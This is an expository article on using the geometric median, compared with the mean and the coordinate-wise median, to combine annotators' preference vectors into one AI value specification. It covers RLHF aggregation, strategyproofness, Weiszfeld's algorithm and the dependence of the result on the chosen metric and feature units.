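# The geometric median as a way to combine annotators' conflicting preferences into one specification for AI behaviour

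## Annotators' preference vectors and the median on a line

The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. On a line it coincides with the ordinary median, the middle value of a sorted list. In a plane or a higher-dimensional space, it is one of several ways to define the middle of a group of points. Location theorists know it as the Fermat–Weber solution, the best site for a facility that serves many users, and statisticians use it because a few outliers cannot move it far. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, it could help combine conflicting judgements about how a system should behave. Developers need to turn these judgements into one value specification, a statement of what the system should prefer in a form that they can use to train or run it.

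The main way to train language models on annotators' judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. Annotators rank several of a model's outputs; developers merge the rankings where more than one person ranked the same outputs; a reward model learns from the result to score any output; and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Coyne argues that the right way to merge rankings depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, their disagreement is noise, and a majority label is often enough. If they speak with some authority for a wider population, their disagreement is part of what the developers set out to collect, and how to merge the rankings becomes a question of fairness and legitimacy.

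### From choices to vectors

Measuring the distance between annotators requires representing each one as a point. The usual way is to describe each option by a list of numbers, its features, and each annotator by a list of the same length, the annotator vector, which gives the weight that person puts on each feature. An option's linear score for an annotator is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the annotator's weight for it. The annotator prefers whichever of two options has the higher score.

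*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) illustrates this with two people who disagree about a self-driving car. One would rather sacrifice pedestrians than passengers and so has a positive weight on the feature that marks pedestrian deaths, while the other has a negative weight on it. Both have a negative weight on the number of lives lost. As an invented example, suppose the first person's vector is (2, −1) and the second's is (−2, −1). An accident that kills five pedestrians has the features (1, 5), and one that kills five passengers has (0, 5). The first person scores these accidents −3 and −5, and the second scores them −7 and −5, so they choose opposite outcomes. The weights also determine how many extra deaths each person would accept to save the group they favour. The first would accept one extra death to save the passengers, but not three. The average of the two vectors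 is (0, −1), which depends only on the number of lives lost.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a complete pipeline of this kind on an unusually large dataset from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 choices, about 14 each. Each outcome had 23 features: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of 20 character types (such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete or a dog), and the total number of victims.

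They then fitted a vector to each person separately. They assumed that a person with vector β picks option x over option z with probability Φ(β·(x − z)), where β·(x − z) is the difference between the two linear scores and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The person is equally likely to pick either option when the scores are equal, and nearly certain to pick the higher-scoring one when the gap is wide. The fitted β is the one that makes the person's actual answers most probable. Noothigattu and colleagues merged all 1.3 million vectors by taking their mean. A car about to crash has no time to run a million separate models, but it can score a handful of options with one averaged vector and take the highest.

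They chose the mean because the averaged vector gives each option the average of the individual voters' scores, and they proved that no other single vector in their model comes closer to the voters' averaged utilities. They also proved that choosing the top-scoring option under the summary vector agrees with a broad class of voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count.

In Noothigattu and colleagues' own test, averaging rarely changed the winner. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged vector picked the same winner as a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This test assumes that the individual models are accurate, which is less certain. In simulations with ten features, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter reproduced the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models learned from 100 comparisons did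 so 92.4% of the time. Visitors to the Moral Machine gave only about 14 comparisons each, from which 23 weights had to be learned, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this may be too few.

The shortage of answers complicates measuring distances between the vectors. When a person gives fewer answers than there are weights, some vector usually fits every answer, and doubling that vector fits them even better, so a plain likelihood fit can't determine the vector's length. One remedy is to assume that all voters' vectors come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's vector. Another is to ask more questions. In a food-donation project with a Pittsburgh nonprofit, many stakeholders each answered up to 100 comparisons, and their fitted models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

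*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses this representation. It fits one 24-entry vector per country to Moral Machine data and scores policies linearly with that vector.

### One reward model for everyone

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard language-model pipeline, which pools everyone's comparisons instead of giving each annotator a separate vector. Developers fit a single reward function r to the pooled data, typically with the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer y beats answer y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). This treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. When the disagreement is real, the fitting procedure still resolves it, in a way that matches the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

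The Borda score of an answer is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Given unlimited comparisons and a reward function r that can give every answer its own score, the fitted reward ranks answers exactly by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues prove this by noting that, at the best fit, a small change in an answer y's reward r(y) makes no first-order difference to the fit. This condition implies that y's Borda score equals its average predicted win rate under r. The predicted win rate rises with r(y), so answers with higher Borda scores always get higher rewards.

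If three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two others rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, but B has the higher Borda score. A wins 60% of its comparisons against either rival, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The pooled reward model therefore ranks B first. If the developers first replace every split vote with its majority label, as Halpern and colleagues report for many prominent deployments, A wins instead, because the procedure then amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. The Borda result is also an idealisation, because a real reward model scores all answers through shared parameters, and its ranking may then differ from Borda's.

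Neither procedure can use a geometric median, because neither forms a vector for each annotator. The geometric median's practical record comes from collaborative machine learning, where *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as widely used to merge model updates from many participants, some of them possibly malicious. Much of its appeal for combining annotators' values comes from how the ordinary median behaves on a line.

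### What the median does well on a line

Suppose five annotators all put weight 1 on helpfulness and differ only in the weight they put on caution: 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean caution weight is the sum divided by the count, which is 1.2. The median is the middle of the sorted list, which is 1. With an even number of annotators, there are two middle values, and the usual convention is to take the point halfway between them.

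A norm is a rule for measuring the length of a vector. Only the zero vector has length zero, stretching a vector by some factor stretches its length by the same factor, and the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for a single number is its absolute value.

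The median minimises the sum of absolute differences, and the geometric median extends this property to more dimensions. When a candidate point moves a small step to the right along the line, its distance to every report on the left grows by that step, and its distance to every report on the right shrinks by the same amount. The total therefore keeps falling while more reports lie to the right than to the left, and it stops falling at the middle report. The location of the minimum depends on how many reports lie on each side, not on how far away they are. In the example, the total is 5 at the median and 5.2 at the mean, which instead minimises the sum of squared differences.

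Bad data therefore do limited harm to the median. If a typing error turns the 3 into 3,000, the mean jumps to 600.6 and the median stays at 1. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push an estimate arbitrarily far away. One report is enough to do this to the mean, so in a large group its breakdown point is practically zero. For the median it is one half. As long as honest reports form a majority, the median cannot lie above the largest honest report or below the smallest, because more than half of the list would then lie on one side of it. With five reports, three must be corrupted to push the median arbitrarily far; with a large odd number, just over half must be. Fewer corrupted reports can still move the median within the range of the honest ones. Adding two reports of 1,000 to the original five, for example, moves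 it from 1 to 2.

Voting theory supplies a different argument. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied committees that choose a position on a line, such as the legal school-leaving age. He assumed that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favourite position and, of any two positions on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. The assumption doesn't specify how a voter compares positions on opposite sides. Black showed that the median of the favourites then beats every alternative in a majority vote. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, sets out the proof for an odd number of voters. The median voter and everyone further right prefer the median to any position on its left, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies in reverse to positions on the right. Among the five annotators, a weight of 1 beats the mean of 1.2 by three votes to two.

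Annotators presumably care about the system's choices rather than the weights themselves, but with one free weight this still supports treating their preferences over weights as single-peaked. Suppose one answer is two units more helpful and its rival is one unit more cautious. The first scores higher for any weight on caution below 2 and the second for any weight above 2, so this pair has a break-even weight of 2. Two weights lead to different choices on a pair exactly when its break-even weight lies between them. Moving the final weight further from an annotator's own, in either direction, can therefore only add to the choices that this annotator would have made differently.

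*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) points out that Black's one-dimensional result does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one respect. The geometric median does not restore the result.

The median on a line is also strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can get a result they like better by misreporting. The annotator at 3 would like more caution than the median provides, but reporting 100 would change nothing, because their report is already to the right of the median. Reporting less than 1 can only move the median left, further from 3. An annotator at the median already has their preferred result. Under the mean, the annotator at 3 can move the outcome from 1.2 to exactly 3 by reporting 12.

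Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits Black with this result for odd numbers of voters. In Vlek's slightly different reading, Black assumed sincere voting, and immunity to manipulation followed as a consequence. Hervé Moulin published the general theorem in 1980. He considered rules that use only the voters' favourite positions, treat all voters alike, and never pick a position when everyone would prefer some other. By Weymark's account, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it picks the median of the n real ballots and n − 1 fixed ones.

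The family includes very different rules, depending on where the fixed ballots are placed. With five annotators there are four fixed ballots. If two are at the far left and two at the far right, they cancel out and the rule returns the plain median. If all four are at the far left, the rule returns the smallest report, which lets the least cautious annotator decide. That rule is as strategyproof as the median, so the case for the median has to rest on something else, such as the majority argument.

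In actual pipelines, annotators answer comparisons and software infers their weights from the answers. The guarantee covers these annotators only if honest answers lead to the right weight. If the software uses 14 answers to estimate a weight of 2 for someone whose true weight is 0.5, that person may well gain by answering differently.

### Ties with an even number of reports

With an even number of reports, every point between the two middle ones has the same smallest total distance to the reports, so a rule must pick among them. Choosing the midpoint can let a person gain by misreporting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two people have true positions 0 and 1. The midpoint is 0.5 if both report truthfully, but if the first person reports −1 instead, it moves to 0, that person's true position.

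With two reports, the midpoint is the mean, so it has the mean's weakness. Larger groups limit how far one person can move the result. For the reports 0, 1, 2 and 3, the midpoint rule gives 1.5, and the person at 1 can bring this down to 1 by reporting 0. No report from that person can bring it lower, because the two middle reports can't be lower than 0 and 2.

Moulin's fixed ballots, which act as fictitious voters, remove the problem. If a fictitious voter at 0.5 joins two people at 0 and 1, the median is 0.5, and it stays there when the first person reports −1 instead of 0. But someone has to decide where to place the fictitious voter. Black's solution was to let one committee member break ties.

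### How far the median depends on the metric

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data points. On a line, it is independent of the metric, the rule for measuring distance, only under certain conditions. The common claim that the median on a line does not depend on the metric is trivially true if "median" means the middle of a sorted list, since sorting needs only an order.

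On a line, every norm gives the same geometric median. Any number x is x times 1, so its length under a norm is |x| times the length of 1. Every norm on a line is therefore a constant multiple of the absolute value, and switching norms multiplies every total distance by the same constant, which doesn't move the minimum.

The claim also holds for some distances that do not come from a norm, namely those where the distance from a to c equals the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c whenever a < b < c. Any such distance can be written as |g(a) − g(b)| for some increasing function g. Because g preserves the order of the reports, the middle report stays in the middle. For example, if developers cubed every annotator's weight on caution, the same annotator would still be the median. With an even number of annotators, however, rescaling can change the midpoint of the two middle reports.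 If those reports are 0 and 1, their midpoint is 0.5, but taking the midpoint on the cubed scale and converting back gives about 0.79.

The share of comparisons on which two weights disagree is a distance that meets this more general condition, because it is the share of comparisons whose break-even weights lie between the two. So when annotators differ in a single weight, no other value of that weight produces fewer total disagreements with them than the median, whatever mix of comparisons the system faces.

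With other metrics, the median can fail to minimise the total distance to the reports. One example is the square root of the ordinary distance. This is a valid metric because a detour through a third point is never shorter, but its distances do not add up along the line. The distance from 0 to 2 is 1.41, while the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 total 2. For the reports 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the total distance from the median, 1, is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1.41 = 4.41. From 0 it is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1.41 + 1.73, or about 4.15, the smallest total anywhere on the line. A cruder metric, which sets the distance between any two different positions at 1, also selects 0 because it is the most common report.

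Under both of these metrics, a small disagreement counts as much as a large one, or nearly as much, which favours exact agreement with a few people over a position in between. An analyst might want that, but would have to argue for it. The issue doesn't arise on a line if the analyst uses only norms, because all norms on a line are multiples of one another. With two or more weights per annotator, this is no longer true, and changing the norm can move the point with the smallest total distance.

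## Computing the geometric median as a balance of equal pulls

Suppose n annotators have the vectors a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The total Euclidean distance from a candidate point z to all of them is

f(z) = ‖z − a₁‖ + ‖z − a₂‖ + … + ‖z − aₙ‖,

and the geometric median is the z with the smallest f(z). Pierre de Fermat posed this problem for three points in the early seventeenth century, and Evangelista Torricelli solved it with ruler and compass. Larger groups have no such neat solution. Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time*, cite a proof that even for five points no formula built from arithmetic and roots gives the answer in general. Software therefore has to approach the answer step by step. It can check whether it has arrived, because the geometric median satisfies a simple balance condition.

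### The balance condition

In a plane, unlike on a line, the effect of a small step on the distance to an annotator's vector depends on the step's angle. A step straight towards the vector shortens the distance by the full length of the step, a step at 60 degrees to that direction shortens it by half as much, and a step at right angles leaves it almost unchanged. The factor is the cosine of the angle, however far away the vector is.

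Each annotator's effect on the total can therefore be drawn as an arrow of length 1 that starts at z and points towards that annotator's vector. The total distance falls fastest in the direction of the sum of these arrows, and it stops falling where they cancel:

(a₁ − z)/‖a₁ − z‖ + (a₂ − z)/‖a₂ − z‖ + … + (aₙ − z)/‖aₙ − z‖ = 0.

Because f is convex, or bowl-shaped, it has no false minima, so any point where the arrows cancel is a geometric median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the arrows as equal pulls, one per voter, and regard this equality as a fairness principle. The mean also balances pulls, but each pull is the whole difference aᵢ − z, so an annotator twice as far away pulls twice as hard.

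The condition needs an addition when z coincides with an annotator's own vector, because that annotator's arrow then has no direction. Suppose k annotators share the vector, and let r be the length of the sum of everyone else's arrows. A small step away from the vector adds k times the length of the step to the k annotators' combined distance. It reduces everyone else's combined distance by at most r times the length of the step, and comes closest to that limit when it follows the sum of their arrows. The step can therefore lower the total only if r is greater than k. Otherwise, the shared vector is a geometric median. When annotators have unequal voting weights, their arrows have those weights as lengths, and k is the total weight at the shared vector.

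Therefore, if more than half of the annotators report the same vector, that vector is the geometric median. If 51 out of 100 do, the other 49 arrows add up to a length of at most 49, even if they all point the same way. That is less than 51, so the other 49 annotators cannot change the result. Exactly half is also enough, but other points can tie with the shared vector if all the reports lie on one line.

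### An example with three annotators

In this example, each vector gives the weight on humour first and the weight on caution second. One annotator dislikes jokes and has the vector (−1, 0), another likes them and has (1, 0), and a third cares only about caution and has (0, 2).

None of the three vectors is the geometric median. At (0, 2), for example, the other two arrows add up to an arrow of length 1.79, which is more than 1. The three arrows must cancel at some other point, where they are 120 degrees apart because they have equal length. By symmetry, that point has the form (0, h). The sideways parts of the first two arrows cancel there, and each has a downward part of h/√(1 + h²). The third arrow points straight up with length 1, so 2h/√(1 + h²) = 1, which gives h = 1/√3, or about 0.577. The geometric median is (0, 0.577) and the mean is (0, 0.667). Measuring distance differently can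 give these annotators a different median.

If the third annotator moves from (0, 2) to (0, 200), their arrow still points straight up with length 1, so the geometric median stays where it was, while the mean's caution weight rises to 66.7. The median also stays there if the third annotator is anywhere else on the vertical axis above 0.577. If they are at (0, 0.3) instead, the sum of the other two arrows there has length only 0.57, and (0, 0.3) becomes the geometric median.

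Sideways moves are different, because they turn the arrow.

| Third annotator | Geometric median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 0.577) | (0, 0.667) |
| (0, 200) | (0, 0.577) | (0, 66.7) |
| (1, 2) | (0.577, 0.423) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| (1, 200) | (0.011, 0.577) | (0.333, 66.7) |
| (200, 200) | (1, 0) | (66.7, 66.7) |

Moving the third annotator from (0, 2) to (1, 2) shifts the geometric median's humour weight by 0.577, compared with 0.333 for the mean. The geometric median can therefore be more sensitive than the mean. The same move from (0, 200) barely shifts the geometric median, because one unit sideways hardly changes the direction of a pull from so far away.

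Moving the third annotator further, to (200, 200), shifts the geometric median only as far as the second annotator's own vector, (1, 0). At that point, the arrows towards the other two annotators are about 135 degrees apart, and two arrows of length 1 add up to a length of 1 or less when the angle between them is at least 120 degrees. For any three annotators whose vectors form a triangle, the geometric median is the corner with an angle of 120 degrees or more, if there is one. Otherwise, it is the interior point where the three arrows are 120 degrees apart.

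The median on a line depends only on which side of it each report lies, but in a plane any change in an annotator's direction from the median can affect it. This causes several differences between the geometric median and the ordinary one.

### When the answer is unique, and where it lies

The geometric median is unique unless all the reports lie on one line. Suppose two different points tied for the smallest total distance to the reports, and consider the point halfway between them. The distance from any report to the halfway point is never more than the average of its distances to the two ends, and it is strictly less if the report is off the line through them. If the reports don't all lie on one line, at least one must be off this line, so the halfway point has a smaller total, which contradicts the assumption. If all the reports do lie on one line, ties are possible, as with the ordinary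 median.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that the geometric median changes continuously with the reports, provided they are not all on one line. When the reports are close to a line, however, a small change in them can still move it a long way. For example, four annotators might form two camps that disagree about humour, with (humour, caution) weights of (−1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01) in one camp and (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) in the other. When four reports are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the geometric median is where the diagonals cross, because the arrows towards opposite corners cancel there. Here that point is (0, 0). If the second camp's caution weights change to 0.03 and −0.03, the diagonals cross at (−0.5, 0). Two changes of 0.02, which could easily be errors in fitting the vectors, have moved the median's humour weight by half a unit.

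The geometric median lies in the convex hull of the reports, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If z were outside this region, a straight line (or, in more dimensions, a flat surface) would separate it from every report. All the arrows would then point across that boundary, so they couldn't cancel.

The choice of median matters when the entries of a vector must satisfy a joint constraint. Suppose three annotators each divide a total weight of 1 among three values, and their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each entry separately, is (0, 0, 0). El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this example to show that the coordinate-wise median can fall outside the convex hull of the vectors it combines. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whose entries still add up to 1.

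### Weiszfeld's algorithm

Write dᵢ for the distance from z to aᵢ. Rearranging the balance condition gives

z = (a₁/d₁ + a₂/d₂ + … + aₙ/dₙ) / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₙ).

The geometric median is thus a weighted average of the reports, in which each report's weight is one over its distance from the median. The distances depend on z, so the formula doesn't give the median directly, but we can guess a point, compute the distances from it, take the weighted average, and repeat from that average. Endre Weiszfeld published this procedure in 1937, when he was 16. *Weiszfeld's Method* (Beck and Sabach, 2014) reports that he was trying to prove a theorem.

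In the three-annotator example, the calculation starts from the mean (0, 0.667), which is 1.202 from each of the first two annotators and 1.333 from the third. The averaging weights are therefore 0.832, 0.832 and 0.750, and the new caution weight is 0.750 × 2 / 2.414 = 0.621. The humour weight stays at 0 by symmetry. Two more steps give the following results.

| Step | Caution weight at start | Distance to first two | Distance to third | New caution weight |
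|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.202 | 1.333 | 0.621 |
| 2 | 0.621 | 1.177 | 1.379 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.598 | 1.165 | 1.402 | 0.587 |

Each step removes slightly more than half of the remaining error, and after three steps the result is within 0.01 of the answer. With the third annotator at (0, 200), the mean is a much worse starting point. The first three steps only bring the caution weight down from 66.7 to 11.8, and it takes ten steps to come within 0.01 of the answer.

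The total distance never rises from one step to the next. Each step moves to the weighted average, which minimises the sum of squared distances, with each square divided by that annotator's distance d from the old point. At the old point this weighted sum equals the old total distance, so at the new point it is at most the old total. If D is an annotator's distance from the new point, then D²/d is at least 2D − d, because (D − d)² can't be negative. Summed over all annotators, this makes the weighted sum at the new point at least twice the new total minus the old total. Twice the new total is therefore at most twice the old total.

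### When a step lands on a report

The formula divides by zero if z coincides with a report. Beck and Sabach recount an example by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, with reports at (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The geometric median is (0, 0), but from a starting point at about (1.62, 0), the first step lands exactly on (1, 0) and the original algorithm can't continue.

Vardi and Zhang, in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth* (2000), fix this by using the condition for an annotator's own vector. When the algorithm lands on a report, it adds up the arrows towards all the others. If the sum's length r is at most k, the number of annotators at that point, the point is the median and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it computes the usual weighted average of the other reports and moves a fraction 1 − k/r of the way towards it. In Kuhn's example, r is 2.41 at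 (1, 0) and k is 1, so the point is not the median. The weighted average of the other reports is (0.257, 0), and the algorithm moves 59% of the way there, to (0.565, 0). Vardi and Zhang prove that with this change the algorithm reaches the geometric median from any starting point, as long as the reports are not all on one line.

Beck and Sabach describe a way to avoid the problem from the start. The algorithm first finds the report with the smallest total distance to the others and tests whether it is the geometric median. If it isn't, one repaired step moves to a point with a smaller total distance than any report has. The total never rises after that, so the algorithm can't land on a report.

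Beck and Sabach remark that in practice Weiszfeld's algorithm does not land on a report unless that report is the geometric median. Landing on another report is more likely when the reports are whole-number scores, because many implementations start from the mean, which may equal one of the reports. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) start from the mean in *RoPoLL*, which combines the scores that several language models, acting as judges, give to the same answer on four or five attributes. To avoid dividing by zero, they treat any distance below a small number η as equal to η. They credit this to Vardi and Zhang, whose repair and convergence proof are different.

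The shortcut can fail at a report that isn't the answer, because the next step from there is only about η times r long. If that length is below the software's stopping tolerance, the software returns the wrong point. In Kuhn's example, with η at 10⁻¹⁰ and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, software started at (1, 0) would stop immediately. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) offers another common fix, which is to leave the coinciding report out of the average. This gets the algorithm moving again, but it also moves the algorithm off the report when that report is the correct answer. Testing r against k avoids both errors and takes about as much computation as one ordinary step.

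### Large groups

Acharya and colleagues report that the computation takes microseconds for up to 20 judges and five attributes. Each step of Weiszfeld's algorithm reads every report once, so even with the Moral Machine's 1.3 million vectors of 23 weights each, a step would read only about 30 million numbers. The number of steps is harder to predict, and Cohen and colleagues warn that convergence can be very slow.

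Cohen and colleagues' own method has a guaranteed running time proportional to nd·log³(n/ε) for n reports with d entries each, which is nearly linear in the size of the data. The method replaces f with a smoother function with a precision setting t, and follows the minimum as t increases. From one setting to the next, the minimum can move far in only one direction, so searching along that direction allows t to grow by a constant factor each time. They also give a cruder method that uses randomly sampled reports and takes time proportional to d/ε², regardless of the number of annotators.

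In both cases, ε is a tolerance on the total distance, which may be at most 1 + ε times the minimum. A small excess in total distance doesn't guarantee that the point is close to the geometric median. In the three-annotator example, the total is 3.732 at the geometric median and 3.737 at the mean, a difference of 0.13%, so the mean would be acceptable with a tolerance of 1%. Developers who need accurate weights should therefore set a much smaller tolerance, or check how nearly the arrows cancel at the point the software returns.

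## Choosing the distance, and what each choice assumes

The geometric median minimises a total of distances, which the analyst computes in two steps. An annotator may disagree with a candidate vector on humour, caution and twenty other features, so the analyst first combines those gaps into one loss for that person, and then combines the losses across annotators. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) separates these steps. Its formula takes the distance d between two people's value systems and raises each distance to the power p before adding. Euclidean distance with p = 1 gives the geometric median.

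### Nine ways to combine three annotators

Three common distances differ in how they combine the gaps between one annotator's preferences and a candidate specification. The city-block distance adds the gaps, the Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, and the largest-coordinate distance counts only the biggest gap. If an annotator differs from the candidate by 3 on humour and 4 on caution, these distances are 7, 5 and 4. The specification can then be chosen to minimise, for example, the sum of all annotators' distances, the sum of their squares, or the largest one.

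The three annotators from the earlier example, with (humour, caution) weights of (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), show how much this matters. All nine combinations give humour a weight of 0, because the annotators are symmetrical around it. They give caution these weights:

| Distance for each person | Smallest sum | Smallest sum of squares | Smallest maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
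| Euclidean | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Largest-coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coordinate-wise median minimises the sum of city-block distances, because that sum splits into a separate total for each feature, and the ordinary median minimises each total. The Euclidean row contains the geometric median, the mean, and the minimax point, which minimises the worst-off annotator's loss. The minimax point, (0, 0.75), is 1.25 away from each of the three annotators.

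In this example, changing the distance used for each person moves the caution weight by up to 1, while changing the way people are combined moves it by at most 0.5. Choosing a distance also means assuming how much annotators mind disagreement. An annotator who disagrees with the specification by one unit on two features, rather than on one, minds twice as much under the city-block distance, 1.41 times as much under the Euclidean distance, and no more under the largest-coordinate distance.

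### The unit of a feature

A distance that combines a difference in humour with a difference in caution must weight one against the other, and the units of the two scales set that weighting even if nobody chose it. Location theory avoids this problem because both axes of a map are in kilometres. Welk (2019) warns in *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* that when the dimensions have no common unit, the geometric median depends on an arbitrary choice of relative scales.

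Suppose developers score each answer's caution from 0 to 1, then switch to a scale from 0 to 4. Every caution figure quadruples, so each annotator's weight on caution must fall to a quarter to keep the overall scores the same, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The table shows the resulting caution weights for the same three annotators, converted back to the original scale.

| Multiplier for caution weights | Geometric median | Smallest sum of largest-coordinate distances | Coordinate-wise median | Mean |
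|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.144 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.577 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 2 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.667 |

Changing only the unit of one axis moves the geometric median from close to the first two annotators to exactly the third annotator's vector. On the rescaled axis, the median is at 0.577 as long as the third annotator's weight is above that, and dividing 0.577 by the multiplier converts it back to the original unit. If the multiplier is below about 0.289, the third annotator's rescaled weight is less than 0.577, and the median is exactly their vector.

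All four of these geometric medians rank answers by caution alone, so here the unit changes no decision. The unit can change a decision if the third annotator is at (1, 2), for example when one answer is two units funnier and its rival is three units more cautious. With a multiplier of 1, the geometric median is (0.577, 0.423) and the more cautious answer scores higher, by 1.27 to 1.15. With a multiplier of 4, the median is (0.235, 0.138) and the funnier answer scores higher, by 0.47 to 0.41.

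Splitting a feature has the same effect as changing its unit. Suppose developers replace a count of warnings with separate counts of medical, legal, financial and other warnings. An annotator who gave every warning a weight of 2 now has a weight of 2 on each of the four counts. A gap of 1 between two annotators' weights becomes four gaps of 1, which make a Euclidean distance of 2. This is equivalent to doubling the caution weights. Splitting the count into 16 kinds is equivalent to quadrupling them, which lowers the geometric median's weight on each warning to 0.144.

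Redundant features have the opposite effect. If four features measure the same thing and the fitting software spreads each person's weight evenly over them, a gap of 1 becomes four gaps of 0.25, with a combined length of 0.5. The geometric median's total weight on caution then rises to 1.155. In the Moral Machine data, 20 of the 23 features count different types of character, so a geometric median of those vectors would depend on how finely the designers had divided the characters into types. The mean that Noothigattu and colleagues used does not have this problem.

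### The choice of axes

The coordinate-wise median does not depend on the units, because changing a feature's unit does not change the order of the annotators on that feature. Welk considers it the more plausible option for quantities with no common unit. However, the result depends on which features the developers use to describe the options.

For example, developers could describe each answer by the average of its humour and caution scores and half the difference between them, which loses no information. An annotator's weights on these new features are the sum and the difference (humour minus caution) of their old weights. For the annotators at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the sums are −1, 1 and 2, with a median of 1, and the differences are −1, 1 and −2, with a median of −1. Converted back to weights on the original features, these medians give (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median of the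 original weights was (0, 0), which scores all answers equally.

The new features rotate the axes by 45 degrees. In a plane, the largest-coordinate distance is a constant multiple of the city-block distance along these rotated axes, which is why it also gave (0, 1).

According to Welk, the coordinate-wise median dates to 1902, when Hayford used the medians of geographical coordinates to find an approximate centre of the US population. Because the result depends on the coordinate system, researchers soon looked for alternatives. *Computing the Oja Median in R* (Fischer, Mosler and colleagues, 2016) illustrates weaknesses of both the coordinate-wise and geometric medians. In its examples, the coordinate-wise median does not rotate with a set of points, and the geometric median of a stretched star-shaped set differs from the stretched geometric median of the original points.

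It may make sense to treat the original axes as special if errors affect single entries, for instance because one feature was hard to score. Rotating the axes would spread a single wrong entry over all the new features. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) derives a limit on how robust to such errors an estimator can be if it rotates with the data, as the geometric median does. The paper also notes that working one coordinate at a time avoids this limit.

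### Medians that ignore both units and axes

A rule is affine equivariant if recoding the features before applying it gives the same answer as applying it first and then recoding the result. The recoding can be any linear change that loses no information, combined with any shift, so it can change units, rotate axes or mix features. The mean is affine equivariant, but the coordinate-wise and geometric medians are not.

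*Some facts about functionals of location and scatter* proves that with two or more features, the mean is essentially the only rule that also passes this test when the recoding loses information, such as by dropping a feature. For the annotators at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), the geometric median gives humour a weight of 0.577. If the developers drop caution before combining the vectors, the humour weights are −1, 1 and 1, and their median is 1. The mean gives humour a weight of 0.333 whether or not the developers drop caution first.

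A common way to make the geometric median affine equivariant is to measure gaps relative to the spread of the reports. *Affine equivariant rank-weighted L-estimation of multivariate location* (2015) names the Mahalanobis norm as the best-known norm of this kind. It measures the distance from z to a as

√((a − z)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − z)),

where C is the covariance matrix of the reports. If the features are uncorrelated, this divides each gap by the standard deviation of that feature's weights across annotators before taking the Euclidean length. *The Asymptotic Properties of the One-Sample Spatial Rank Methods* (2023) describes the procedure: standardise the data with a matrix of this kind, find the geometric median, and convert it back. *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) describes a variant for k features that takes one report as the origin and uses k others to set the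 axes and units.

Standardising each weight by its spread among annotators assumes that the spread is a suitable unit for measuring disagreement. If humour weights range from 0.9 to 1.1 and caution weights from −5 to 5, standardising makes these two disagreements about equally important. That is reasonable if the spread is measurement noise, but if it reflects conflicting values, standardising makes the largest conflict count about as much as a trivial one.

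In small groups, affine equivariance can also remove the median's resistance to extreme reports, which is the reason for using a median. Welk notes that the standardised geometric median of three points is always their mean. One extreme report can therefore move it as far as it would move the mean. The two coincide because a linear recoding can turn any triangle into an equilateral one, where a rule that treats all three annotators alike has to pick the centre, and converting the centre back gives the mean. The same argument applies to any 24 annotators with 23 weights each, provided that their vectors don't all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions.

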